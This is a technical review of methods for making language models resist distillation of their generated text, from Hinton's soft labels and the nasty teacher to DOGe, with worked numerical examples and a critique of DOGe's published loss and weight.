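# Training language models to resist distillation of their generated text

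## How is a language model copied from its text, and what counts as resisting it?

Distillation is the practice of training one language model to reproduce the output of another. The model that supplies the output is the teacher, and the model in training is the student. A developer collects prompts, runs them through the teacher, saves the replies, and trains the student to give the same replies to the same prompts. Companies do this with their own large models to get smaller and cheaper ones. It becomes a grievance when an outsider does it without permission, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all complained publicly about such copiers, as Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) note in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*

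Providers forbid the practice in their terms of service, but Jiang (2026) points out in *DistillGuard* that they can't tell a copier's queries from anyone else's. Some researchers have therefore tried to protect the replies themselves by altering the teacher so that its text still serves ordinary users but makes poor training data. They call a teacher undistillable when it does its own task well but students learn little from it or end up worse, which is always a matter of degree. The idea began with classifiers, whose output probabilities a defender can train to mislead a copier. A chatbot's customers see words and usually no probabilities, so it is far from obvious that the idea carries over.

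### From scores to words

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, write the function as

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where zᵢ is the logit of token i and T is a setting called the temperature, normally 1. Suppose the text so far is "The sun rises in the", and pretend the vocabulary holds only "east", "morning" and "west", with logits 4.38, 2.94 and 0. At temperature 1 the probabilities come out at 0.80, 0.19 and 0.01. At temperature 2 they flatten to 0.63, 0.30 and 0.07.

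The next step is to choose one token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, here "east". Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so about one reply in five would continue with "morning". Either way, the chosen token is added to the text, and the model computes probabilities for the next one. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it.

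### Learning from probabilities, learning from text

Hinton and his co-authors trained their students on the teacher's full set of probabilities, now known as soft labels. They argued that the probabilities of wrong answers carry information. An image classifier may give a photograph of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is many times larger than its chance of being a carrot, and the difference reflects how the classifier generalizes. On handwritten digits, their large network made 67 test errors. A smaller network made 146 when trained the ordinary way and 74 when it also had to match the large network's soft labels. In another experiment, they removed every 3 from the student's training data. After they corrected a single bias term, the student recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, having learned what a 3 looks like from the teacher's probabilities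 on other digits.

The step from probabilities to text came a year later, in machine translation. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, began with a word-by-word version of the soft-label method, in which the student matches the teacher's distribution over the next word at every position. They then wanted the student to match the teacher's distribution over whole sentences. The loss for that is a sum over every sentence the teacher could possibly write, far too many to compute. So they replaced the sum with one sentence, the most probable one they could find by beam search, a procedure that extends several promising partial sentences in parallel. What remains is the negative log-likelihood of the teacher's tokens:

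L = −log p(y | x) = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the teacher's reply, and p is the student's probability. If the teacher wrote "east" and the student gave "east" a probability of 0.5, that position adds 0.69 to the loss (with natural logarithms). At a probability of 0.05, it adds 3.00. Training adjusts the student to reduce the total loss. The formula doesn't use the teacher's own probabilities, so a copier doesn't need them. This is sequence-level distillation, the usual kind for large language models.

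In Kim and Rush's German–English experiments, the sentence found by the simplest search held on average only 1.3% of the teacher's probability. Students that learned from generated sentences still did better than the word-level students on English to German, and about equally well on Thai to English. A copier can also sample replies instead of taking the most probable one, an option Kim and Rush mention in a footnote. The intractable loss equals the average of −log p(y | x) over replies drawn from the teacher, so with enough samples, someone who sees only text minimizes the same quantity as someone who sees the teacher's entire distribution over replies, but with more noise. Withholding probabilities therefore makes copying less efficient but does not prevent it.

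### What the copier gets to see

Customers' programs reach commercial models through an API, an interface that accepts a prompt and returns a reply. The provider decides what else the API returns, and probabilities have become scarce. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) reported that no production model that its authors knew of returned the full set of logits, though many APIs gave log probabilities for a few top-scoring tokens. Many providers have since restricted even those, because they help outsiders extract information about the model. OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6* tells customers to remove log probabilities from any request that uses reasoning, and reasoning can't be turned off in GPT-6 Astra. On Google's developer forum, J_Kvt asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* where the log probabilities had gone, and was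 told that Gemini 3 models intentionally no longer return them.

Providers also restrict access to reasoning traces, the step-by-step working a model writes before its final answer. According to Anthropic's API documentation page *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw trace. The customer gets a summary written by a different model, though most recent models return an empty field unless the customer asks for the summary.

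A trace is valuable to a copier because it shows how to break a problem down as well as the final answer. Jiang measured this effect with Qwen3-14B as the teacher and the smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the student. The student solved 67.8% of MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, after training on full worked replies, but only 31.4% after training on the same replies with the working removed. Removing the working did not lower the student's programming scores, perhaps because in code the answer already contains most of the reasoning. The gap in mathematics scores probably overstates how much information the traces held, since training on bare answers also teaches the student to answer without working, which itself lowers its scores.

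Jiang also sets out the basic threat model, the assumptions about what each side can do. The provider can alter replies before sending them but cannot see what happens to them afterwards. The copier can send any prompt, and starts with a student model and the computing power to fine-tune it. The naive copier sends each prompt once and trains on the replies as received. Libon and colleagues found that researchers had tested their defenses almost exclusively against this naive copier. They want every test to report the query budget (the number of API calls), the data budget (the number of distinct prompts the copier has), and the interface profile (everything the API accepts and returns). Work the copier does offline on saved text is not counted, because the provider cannot limit it.

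An adaptive copier suspects a defense and changes the data or the training to get around it. Stopping a naive copier is necessary for stopping an adaptive one, but not sufficient.

### Two goals and a game

Li, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *DOGe*, a method that fine-tunes a teacher's output layer, state formally what a defender wants. Let P stand for accuracy on a task. T is the original teacher and T* the defended teacher. S is the clean student, distilled from T, and S* is a student of the same design distilled from T*. The defender wants both

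P(T*) ≥ P(T) − ε

P(S*) ≪ P(S)

The first line requires the defended teacher to stay within a small tolerance ε of its old accuracy. The second requires its student to be much worse than the clean student, and this should hold for any student architecture when the copier has only the teacher's text. The sign ≪ ("much less than") has no number attached, so two papers can both report success by quite different standards. No one can test every possible student, since a copier might start from a model that does not exist yet, so defenders use small proxy models in place of the unknown student and hope the effect carries over.

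Li and colleagues treat the problem as a leader-follower game, which economists call a Stackelberg game. The defender moves first and fixes the teacher. The copier then trains the best student they can on the resulting text. Anticipating this, the defender looks for the teacher that maximizes

P(T*) − λ · P(S*)

where S* is whatever student the copier's training produces from that teacher's text. The number λ sets the exchange rate. With λ = 1, a change that costs the teacher 2 points and the student 10 is worth making. With λ = 0.1 it is not, because the student's loss then counts for only 1 point. Solving the game exactly would mean training a new student to completion for every candidate teacher, so practical methods replace the inner step with something cheaper.

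Moving first is a real handicap. Once the copier has saved the text, the provider cannot revise it, while the copier can study it for as long as they like. The follower in Li and colleagues' version makes little use of this and simply minimizes the ordinary distillation loss. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, let the follower filter the released text or give some of it more weight before training. To keep both players within bounds they use KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

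KL(P ‖ Q) = Σᵢ Pᵢ · ln(Pᵢ / Qᵢ)

P and Q now stand for distributions, not accuracies. The divergence is zero when the distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Let Q be the original teacher's probabilities, 0.80 for "east", 0.19 for "morning" and 0.01 for "west". If P is a defended teacher with probabilities 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, the three terms are −0.093, 0.123 and 0, and the divergence is about 0.03. If the defended teacher instead has 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, the terms are −0.235, 0.069 and 0.805, and the divergence is 0.64. Nearly all of that comes from "west", which the defended teacher would write 25% of the time and the original 1% of the time. The order of P and Q also matters, and swapping them in the second case gives 0.29.

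In Allouah and colleagues' game, the defender may choose any teacher whose average KL divergence from the original stays under a limit. The direction of KL divergence they chose heavily penalizes text the original would hardly ever write. A separate limit restricts how far the copier's reweighted training data may drift from the text the teacher released, because a copier can drop or emphasize replies but cannot add ones the teacher never wrote. When this second limit is zero, the copier is the naive copier. KL divergence is only a proxy for usefulness. A model can stay very close to the original on average and still get one decisive digit wrong, so a test of the first goal has to measure the teacher's accuracy directly.

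### Which students to compare

Testing the second goal requires three students that start from the same base model. The untouched student gets no distillation. The clean student trains on the original teacher's text, and the third trains on the defended teacher's text, using the same prompts and training settings as the clean student.

Suppose a student model scores 40% on a test before distillation and 60% after training on text from an undefended teacher, a gain of 20 points. If it scores 50% after training on the defended teacher's text instead, the defense has removed half the gain, but the copier still has a reason to distill because the student improves by 10 points. If it scores 30%, distillation has made the student worse.

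These results are hard to interpret without the untouched student's score. Jiang reports a defense's effect as the defended score divided by the clean score, which here gives 0.83 for the 50% student and 0.50 for the 30% student. On that scale, a student that gained nothing from distillation would get 0.67, but calculating this requires the untouched student's score of 40%. With a weaker base model, the value would be different.

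The 30% result is also less of an improvement on 40% than it seems. A copier who checks the student on a few held-out problems will notice the damage, throw the data away and go back to the untouched model. Libon and colleagues point out that nobody would use the data as it stood from a defense whose students had fallen below the undistilled baseline. A defense can therefore take away at most the gain from distillation, plus the cost of the queries, from a copier who checks.

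Comparisons of defenses also need to control for teacher accuracy, because worse teachers tend to produce worse students even without a defense. Suppose the defense in the example lowers the teacher's accuracy from 90% to 80% and the student's from 60% to 50%. A provider could also have lowered the teacher's accuracy to 80% by raising the sampling temperature. If a student of that teacher scores 54%, six of the ten lost points come from having a worse teacher and only four from the defense. Researchers therefore compare defenses at matched teacher accuracy. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, Allouah and colleagues started from an undefended teacher at 87.2% and tuned two rival defenses to bring teacher accuracy to 82.1% and 81.6% before comparing the students. Honest users would also lose those five or so points of accuracy.

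## Does undistillability built into logits carry over to generated text?

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Undistillable*, introduced the "nasty teacher", an image classifier whose top answer stays about as accurate as before while its other probabilities mislead a student. They trained an ordinary classifier T, and then a second one of the same design, T*, to minimize

CE(T*) − ω · τ² · KL(T* ‖ T)

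CE is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that T* gives the correct label, so this term keeps the top answer right. The KL term has a minus sign, so it rewards T* for moving its probabilities, computed at temperature τ, away from those of T. The weight ω balances the two terms. Because the CE term holds the correct label in place, the KL term mostly changes the probabilities of the wrong labels. For example, T* may give a photograph of a bird a second peak at "dog", and a student trained on that output learns a false similarity between the two classes.

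On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the nasty teacher scored 77.42% and the ordinary one 77.44%. ShuffleNetV2, a small network, scored 71.2% when it learned from the true labels alone, 74.2% with the ordinary teacher's soft labels added, and 64.5% with the nasty teacher's. MobileNetV2, another small network, fell from 69.1% with the true labels alone to 3.5% with the nasty teacher's soft labels added. Jandial, Khasbage and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling the Undistillable*, later increased what students learned from nasty teachers by up to 68.63%. But all of Ma and colleagues' students trained on the teacher's probabilities. A copier who kept only the nasty teacher's top label would have collected labels about as accurate as the ordinary teacher's, and the student would not have trained on the misleading probabilities.

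### When the distortion has to become words

Someone copying a chatbot is in much the same position as that label-only copier, except that the chatbot may draw its tokens at random. Suppose a teacher has written "The capital of Australia is" and gives the next token a 0.7 probability of being "Canberra", 0.2 of being "the" (as in "the city of Canberra") and 0.1 of being "Sydney". A defended version of the teacher changes these to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. A copier with access to the probabilities would train the student to give "Sydney" a high probability, four times that of "the".

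Under greedy decoding, both teachers write "Canberra", so the user gets the right answer and the copier saves the same token from either teacher. Training on that token gives exactly the clean student. If the defended teacher keeps the undefended teacher's top token at every step, it always continues from the same text and produces the same whole reply, however badly its other probabilities are scrambled.

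Under sampling, "Sydney" appears 40% of the time instead of 10%. This distortion does reach the student, which learns from many sampled replies roughly how often the teacher picks each token. But users get their replies from the same distribution, so 40% of them are told that the capital is Sydney. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 barely helps, because the defended teacher would still write "Sydney" 38% of the time, compared with 2% for the original.

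The defender could try making the bad tokens rare. Suppose each step carries only a 1% chance of one. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one bad token in a 200-token reply is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

To spoil no more than one reply in twenty, the defender would have to lower the rate of odd tokens to about one in 3,900, and then nineteen in twenty of the copier's saved replies would be clean too. This calculation somewhat overstates the damage, since many odd tokens do no harm. Readers skip over a strange word, and a model can correct its own mistake. Still, making damage rarer in users' replies makes it equally rare in the student's training data.

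In *Antidistillation is Cheap*, Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026) point out that a defense against soft-label copying can corrupt the probabilities and leave the writing fluent, whereas a defense against copying from text has to alter the text itself, which risks making it unnatural. They propose sending altered text only to customers whom a detector has flagged as copiers. They assume the detector and leave its design to others, so their defense depends on an unspecified method for telling copiers from other customers.

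### Defenses for language models that still act on logits

Some researchers have carried the nasty teacher's idea over to language models and kept the logits as the thing to protect. The most fully worked-out version comes from Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models*, who start from the question of what soft labels give a student that the bare next token does not. Take the openings "The sun rises in the" and "The opposite of west is". Both continue with "east", but the runners-up differ, perhaps "morning" in one case and "north" in the other. The logits therefore carry information about the context beyond the token itself. Fang and colleagues measure it as a conditional mutual information,

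I(X ; Z | Y)

where X is the prompt and the text so far, Y is the correct next token, and Z is the teacher's logits. The quantity is zero when, for someone who already knows the next token, the logits reveal nothing more about the context.

To reduce the mutual information, they leave the teacher's weights unchanged and multiply its logits by a matrix before the softmax. A full matrix would need an entry for every pair of tokens in the vocabulary, so they use the identity matrix plus a product of two thin matrices, which adds about 0.1% to the model's parameters. They prove that no such transformation can increase the mutual information, but this does not guarantee a reduction. An invertible matrix destroys no information, since anyone who knew the matrix could undo it, so any protection has to come from how they train the matrix.

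Computing the mutual information directly is infeasible for a language model, so they train the matrix on a substitute:

CE + λ · cos(g, g′)

Here g is the gradient direction in which the original logits would push a proxy student's parameters during distillation, and g′ is the same for the transformed logits. Their cosine is 1 when the two directions agree and 0 when they are at right angles. It fell from 1 to about −0.2 in training, so the transformed logits were pushing the proxy slightly against the original direction. As in the nasty teacher, the cross-entropy term preserves the teacher's accuracy, which collapsed when Fang and colleagues left the term out. They acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof linking the gradient term to mutual information.

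One set of tests of the matrix used Qwen2.5-7B as the teacher and smaller models of the same family as students, and a second set used Llama models. On the GSM8K word problems, the Qwen student with 1.5 billion parameters scored 58.8% after training on reference solutions alone, 62.9% with the original teacher's logits added, and 58.5% with the defended logits, so the defense removed the whole benefit of having a teacher. The student with 3 billion parameters kept about 70% of its gain, scoring 68.4% with reference solutions alone, 73.1% with the original logits, and 71.7% with the defended ones. The defense worked better on MATH-500, where the larger student scored 50.8% with the original logits but 44.0% with the defended ones, below the 49.4% it reached from reference solutions alone. The teacher's own score also fell, from 53.8% to 50.4%. The defense had a stronger effect on models that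 had served as proxies during the matrix's training, which lost an average of 8.8 points on GSM8K, compared with 4.5 for other students.

None of these students learned from the defended teacher's text. Each trained on an equal mix of two losses, one for matching the teacher's logits and one for reproducing a reference solution. The reference solutions came with the datasets, except for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam without worked answers, for which Fang and colleagues generated the reasoning with undefended models. The defense affects only the logit loss. A copier who sets that loss's weight to zero is doing ordinary fine-tuning on text, and the matrix can affect the student only if the defended teacher generated that text.

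This objective also seems unlikely in principle to do much against a copier who sees only text. Fang and colleagues point out that if the logits are reduced to a bare label, with all the probability on one token, the mutual information reaches its minimum of zero and soft-label distillation becomes ordinary fine-tuning on labels. A text-only copier already trains this way, so a defense that was perfect by this measure would reduce other copiers to the same position without hindering the text-only copier.

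In practice the matrix does change some of the words. Fang and colleagues used greedy decoding throughout, so when their defended teachers phrased solutions differently, some top tokens must have changed. For example, one problem asked how many blue birds were in six trees. The original Llama-3.1-8B multiplied three trees by seven birds and two trees by four, then added up all the birds. The defended version went through the trees one at a time and added 7 + 7 + 7 + 4 + 4 + 3. Both got 32. The second solution looks like good training data to a human reader, but whether a student would learn less from it is an open question.

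*Undistillable Open Language Models with Teacher Scrambling*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, considers a different situation, in which a developer has released a model's weights but somehow made them impossible to modify, and wants to prevent others from distilling the model into one they can modify. Teacher Scrambling trains the teacher with a loss that scrambles the ranking of its logits while preserving its performance on tasks. In the Canberra example, that could mean ranking "Sydney" above "the" while leaving "Canberra" on top. Students of a scrambled teacher did worse than students trained with label smoothing, a standard technique that gives the correct token most of the probability and spreads the rest evenly over the other tokens. Label smoothing needs no teacher, so a teacher that produces worse students than label smoothing does isn't worth distilling for its soft labels.

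The abstract gives no figures and mentions no student trained on generated text alone. That test is important here because a copier who holds the weights also chooses how to decode. If the scrambling leaves the top token in place, the copier can generate unlimited text by greedy decoding, and the scrambled ranks won't affect it. *Un-Distillable LLMs via Entropy-Perturbed Logits* derives lower bounds on the error of any student trained on obfuscated outputs, with a distillation loss that grows at least as fast as the square of the obfuscation strength. Its abstract doesn't mention a text-only student either.

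For commercial models, these methods mostly protect log probabilities that providers already withhold in part or in full. Li and colleagues say they took a new approach with DOGe because earlier active defenses assumed a copier who matches logits, and so fail against one who has only the text.

### What a student picks up from text

A defender who can't use hidden probabilities has to make the text itself less useful for training, so it helps to know which of the text's properties (content, order of steps, and style) a student model learns from.

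In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's replies. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best copies' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better, but on benchmarks of knowledge and coding the copies did no better than their base models, and sometimes worse. They had learned to produce confident, well-organized answers that were often false, which suggested that cheap copying might transfer little besides style. Narrow copying worked much better. Training on some 6,000 ChatGPT answers to one kind of factual question brought the student close to ChatGPT on that kind of question. These experiments predate the long reasoning traces that copiers now want most, and training on those traces has turned out to transfer much more than style.

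Lippmann and Yang (2025), in *Style over Substance*, tried to find out how much of that transfer is style after all. They studied about 17,000 successful traces from a reasoning model and found a common pattern. The model frames the problem, explores approaches, checks them and pulls the results together, and it marks the turns with phrases such as "Wait" and "What if". They then prompted GPT-4o, a model without special training in reasoning, to write solutions in the same manner. One group of students trained on about 18,000 traces from R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, and another on the same number of GPT-4o's imitations. For both sets, Lippmann and Yang kept only solutions with correct answers. They also made a version of the imitations altered to end in wrong answers, and one of the R1 data with the traces removed. The students' scores on MATH-500, in percent, were:

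| Student | Before training | R1 traces | GPT-4o imitations | Imitations with wrong answers | Answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 36.4 | 68.4 | 64.2 | 48.2 | 40.6 |
| Ministral, 8B | 52.8 | 78.2 | 77.0 | 62.8 | 56.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 76.8 | 89.0 | 83.4 | 80.2 | 78.8 |

The imitations gave the smallest student 87% of the gain it got from real R1 traces, and the Ministral student 95%. The largest student got only 54%, so a strong student's gain may depend more on R1's knowledge. Even traces with wrong answers helped all three students.

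Lippmann and Yang don't claim that style alone improves reasoning, since the altered traces still contain correct reasoning up to the answer. Their results therefore don't show that a defender need only spoil the style. The main results also include no student trained on GPT-4o's ordinary worked solutions, and GPT-4o solves 75.4% of MATH-500 without any help, far more than the two smaller students. Some of the gain credited to style may come from training on thousands of correct solutions from a stronger model.

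Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, separated the ingredients more cleanly by altering one at a time. They took 4,618 correct traces from the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview, damaged them in various ways, and trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version. For wrong answers they used an equal number of traces in which the teacher had really gone wrong. These are the student's average scores on four mathematics benchmarks, in percent:

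| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (the untouched student) | 56.7 |
| Correct traces | 66.3 |
| Traces with wrong answers | 63.1 |
| Half of all digits replaced at random | 64.2 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| All sentences with words like "wait" removed | 63.0 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted, leaving the written-up solution | 49.5 |
| Extra steps inserted, at the highest rate tested | 44.5 |

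Differences of about a point mean little here, since removing a fifth of the "wait" sentences hurt slightly more than removing all of them. Wrong answers and many wrong digits lowered the student's score by a few points, while shuffling the steps wiped out the entire gain. The result with every digit replaced shows that content matters, but the student tolerated a lot of false detail as long as each step followed from the one before. The "wait" sentences mattered much less than Lippmann and Yang's description of good traces might suggest. But their idea of style also included a trace's length and how often it turns back, which are as much a part of its structure as its vocabulary. When Li, Cao and colleagues deleted two-thirds of the steps, the student used the reasoning keywords 45 times as often as before training, but its accuracy did not improve accordingly.

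Falsifying details therefore harms a defender's customers far more than it hinders distillation. A solution with half its digits wrong is useless to a customer, yet training on thousands of them lowered the student's score by only 2.1 points. Disordering the reasoning is a much better tradeoff, at least in principle. Li, Cao and colleagues shuffled only the thinking and left the written-up solution intact, so a customer who read just the solution would have lost nothing, while the student's score fell by ten points.

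But those edits came after the teacher had finished writing. A teacher trained to write disordered reasoning has to reach its own answer from that reasoning, because every token it writes depends on the text before it. An image classifier doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't use its misleading probabilities to compute its top answer.

### What is left of the nasty teacher

The aim of preserving the teacher while misleading its students carries over to text largely unchanged, as does the form of the objective. For DOGe, Li and colleagues use the nasty teacher's two-part objective, with proxy students in place of the ordinary classifier. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) pursues the same aim by using reinforcement fine-tuning to make the teacher hard to distill.

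A nasty teacher could do nearly all its damage in logits that ordinary users never looked at, but generated text has no such hiding place. A teacher defended against text-only copying has to choose different words at least some of the time, and users see those words too. This makes the two-part objective harder to satisfy. The accuracy term has to protect a whole sequence of tokens, and a correct final answer no longer guarantees that the reply is pleasant to read or easy to check.

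Generated text does give a defender some options that a classifier's outputs don't. A language model can work through an arithmetic problem correctly in many ways, and some of them may teach a student model less than others. The defender can also degrade the reasoning trace while keeping the answer correct, which has little effect on the many customers who skip the trace. It would harm customers who read the trace to check an answer or learn how to solve the problem themselves. If a provider is sure that nobody needs the trace, it can simply withhold it. Training a teacher to write a misleading trace therefore makes most sense when customers want to see some reasoning but won't examine it closely.

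## How does DOGe fine-tune a model so that its text misleads students?

DOGe, short for Defensive Output Generation, trains a teacher to write reasoning that students learn badly from, while trying to keep its final answers correct. Li and colleagues take a finished reasoning model, retrain one layer for 100 steps, and serve the result in place of the original. The retrained model writes this reasoning at its usual speed, so the provider doesn't need to do anything extra for each prompt.

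### The layer that changes

Most of a language model is a stack of layers that reads the text so far and condenses it into a list of numbers called the hidden state, h. After the stack comes the output layer, a matrix W with one row for every token in the vocabulary. Multiplying the two gives the logits:

z = W h

A token's logit is high when its row of W matches the hidden state well. DOGe freezes the stack and trains only W. In a model with 8 billion weights, a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and a hidden state of 4,000 numbers, W holds 600 million weights, less than a tenth of the total. Training W alone takes less time and memory than training the whole model, and a provider can keep two versions of W on one server and switch between them.

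This choice also limits what the defense can do. W works on one hidden state at a time, so it can only make certain tokens more or less likely when a certain kind of hidden state comes up. This rules out planning a misleading argument, but W's influence still builds up over a reply, since one changed token early on can lead to a different solution.

### The training procedure

Li and colleagues first had the original teacher answer questions from either GSM8K or Tulu, a broad collection of instructions, and saved its replies as training text. They never mixed the two datasets. Most experiments used one proxy student per teacher: Qwen2.5-3B for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and Qwen3-4B for Qwen3-8B. Each proxy has the same vocabulary as its teacher because the method compares their probabilities token by token. The students in the final tests were always different models from the proxies,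 and some had different vocabularies.

The printed training loss has two parts:

L = L_SFT + λ · L_adv

L_SFT is the supervised loss, the negative log-likelihood of the saved replies. The teacher wrote those replies itself, so this part rewards it for continuing to write as it did before, whether or not it was right. L_adv is the adversarial part, the average KL divergence between the teacher's probabilities P_T and those of the N proxies:

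L_adv = (1/N) Σᵢ KL(P_T ‖ P_proxy,i)

A mask then limits the adversarial part to the reasoning. The mask mₜ is 1 if token t belongs to the reasoning and 0 if it belongs to the final answer, and the gradient for W at token t is

∇L_SFT,t + λ · mₜ · ∇L_adv,t

Some models mark the end of their reasoning with a special token, which makes it easy to separate the reasoning from the answer. For others, Li and colleagues search for typical answer phrases such as "The answer is:".

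Each training step goes as follows:

1. Run a batch of questions and saved replies through the frozen stack to get the hidden state at every position.
2. Multiply each hidden state by W and apply softmax to get the teacher's probabilities.
3. Compute the supervised loss on the saved tokens.
4. Run the same text through the proxies and compute the KL divergence at every position.
5. Drop the divergence's gradient at answer tokens, multiply the rest by λ, add the supervised gradient, and update W.

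The batch size was 128, so 100 steps covered 12,800 replies, counting repeats. The learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁵, λ was 3 × 10⁻⁵, and the temperature was 2. The proxies stay fixed during fine-tuning, so in practice the follower in DOGe's leader-follower game is a model that has not yet trained on any of the teacher's text.

The mask only partly protects the answers. It removes the adversarial gradient at answer tokens, but the same matrix W produces both reasoning and answers, so a change learned from reasoning tokens can alter answer tokens too. Only the supervised loss counteracts this, and during training every answer follows the original teacher's unaltered reasoning. In use, the defended teacher has to answer from reasoning it has altered. No term in the loss measures whether it can still reach the right answer that way, so Li and colleagues had to test its accuracy after training.

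### One token, worked through

Suppose a saved reply begins "Tom has 3 bags of 4 apples," and continues with "so". At that position the teacher gives "so" a probability of 0.6, "which" 0.3 and "and" 0.1. The proxy gives them 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The divergence is

0.6 · ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.3 · ln(0.3/0.2) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.1) ≈ 0.029

Now let training swap the teacher's first two probabilities, so that it gives "so" 0.3 and "which" 0.6. The divergence rises to about 0.405, which is what the defender wants. But the saved token is "so", and the supervised loss on it rises from −ln 0.6 ≈ 0.51 to −ln 0.3 ≈ 1.20. The swap gains 0.38 of divergence at a cost of 0.69 in supervised loss. (These figures leave out the temperature. At a temperature of 2, which flattens both distributions, the swap raises the divergence from 0.008 to 0.094.)

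The teacher can gain divergence with a much smaller increase in supervised loss. Suppose there is a fourth token, a stray foreign word to which both models give a probability of one in a million. If the teacher moves a tenth of its probability to that word, taking it proportionally from the other three tokens, the divergence rises to 1.08 and the supervised loss only to 0.62. This is because KL divergence with the teacher's distribution first gives the most weight to tokens that the proxy would almost never write. The objective therefore favors an occasional bizarre word over a sensible alternative such as "which".

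That fits an example Li and colleagues present as a rare failure, in which a defended teacher mixed languages and inserted disruptive words before reaching a correct answer. In the example they consider typical, the reasoning is coherent but full of doubt and repeated checking. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria and colleagues, 2026) shows a case between the two, a solution to a school word problem that looks plausible until the phrase "savings account vertical straight line".

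### The sign and the weight

The printed loss has a mistake, or at least can't be read literally. Training adjusts W to reduce the total loss. Since the loss adds the KL term, training would also reduce the divergence, and in the example it would pull the teacher toward the proxy's 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The copier would then get text that resembles a small model's own writing and is easy for a small model to imitate. The printed algorithm has the same problem, because it subtracts the gradient of the combined loss at each step.

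Everywhere else, Li and colleagues describe the opposite. Their text speaks of maximizing the divergence, and the update in their appendix steps uphill on it. The loss that matches this description has a minus sign, as the nasty teacher's did:

L = L_SFT − λ · L_adv

*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) also describes DOGe as maximizing the divergence, and uses it as a baseline. *JudgeStealer* (2026), which presents an attack for copying a model's skill at grading answers, tests that attack against a defense of the same design that maximizes the divergence too. The experiments support this reading. When Li and colleagues raised λ to 10⁻⁴, the accuracy of both the teacher and its student fell to nearly zero. Pushing a teacher away from a competent smaller model without limit could easily cause that, while pulling it closer should not,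 so the plus sign is most likely a notation error.

The printed value of λ, 0.00003, is harder to explain. In the example, the swap lowers the corrected loss only if λ is above 1.84, and even the stray foreign word requires a λ of about 0.1. Smaller shifts in probability raise the supervised loss less, because the replies came from the teacher itself and that loss is nearly flat around the teacher's old probabilities. Still, if each position could move independently and the saved replies were fair samples from the teacher, the two parts of the loss would balance once the probability of "which" had risen from 0.3 to about 0.300003, a change too small to have a noticeable effect on a student.

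Tripling λ to 10⁻⁴ should shift the balance only about three times as far, but in the experiments it ruined the teacher's performance. The code used in those experiments therefore very probably gave the KL term far more weight than the formulas imply.

The difference could come from how the program averages. If it averages the supervised loss over all tokens but sums the KL term, it in effect multiplies λ by the number of tokens. With 128 replies of 300 tokens each, this multiplies λ by 38,400 and gives an effective weight of 1.15, about the size at which the example begins to make sense. However, the printed algorithm sums both losses over tokens and divides both by the number of replies. The temperature doesn't explain the difference either, because flattening the distributions mostly weakens the KL term.

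This matters for reproducing DOGe, since λ = 3 × 10⁻⁵ could give a strong defense in one program and practically none in another. *Trace Rewriting* used the published λ and temperature for its baseline, which gives the same defense only if the two programs also scale the losses alike. A reimplementation should take both the sign and the scaling from the code Li and colleagues released instead of from the printed formulas. Even with the right scaling, they warn, λ is hard to control and takes an extensive search to set.

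### Is text unlike the proxy's bad training data?

Li and colleagues support the method with what they call Theorem 1. They assume that raising the divergence from the proxies produces reasoning that is also difficult for other students to learn from, and conclude that a student of the defended teacher will do significantly worse than a student of a teacher trained with the supervised loss alone. The assumption already contains most of the conclusion. The theorem puts no number on "significantly", and Li and colleagues justify the assumption by pointing to their experiments, so the theorem adds little to the experimental evidence for DOGe.

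The argument behind the theorem is the reason for using divergence from a proxy. It starts from the claim that text written by the proxy is very good training data, meaning that each update on it moves a student toward better performance on the task. A teacher that diverges far from the proxy rarely writes such text, so its students should improve less.

The claim about the proxy's text fails in the simplest case, a student identical to the proxy. When a student trains on a token, the update raises that token's logit and lowers the others. Averaged over many samples, the push on each logit is proportional to

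P_text − P_S

where P_text is how often the token appears in the training text and P_S is the probability the student already gives it. If the student is the proxy and the text comes from the proxy, the two are equal for every token. The pushes cancel out, and on average the student learns nothing. The text that Li and colleagues treat as ideal is useless to that student.

The same formula shows that the divergence can grow without the student learning anything false. In the apple example, the original teacher's text pushes such a student by −0.1 on "so" and +0.1 on "which". After the swap, the pushes are −0.4 and +0.4, and the divergence is about fourteen times as large. The larger pushes affect only the student's choice of connecting word, and "So he has 12" and "which makes 12" are equally good arithmetic.

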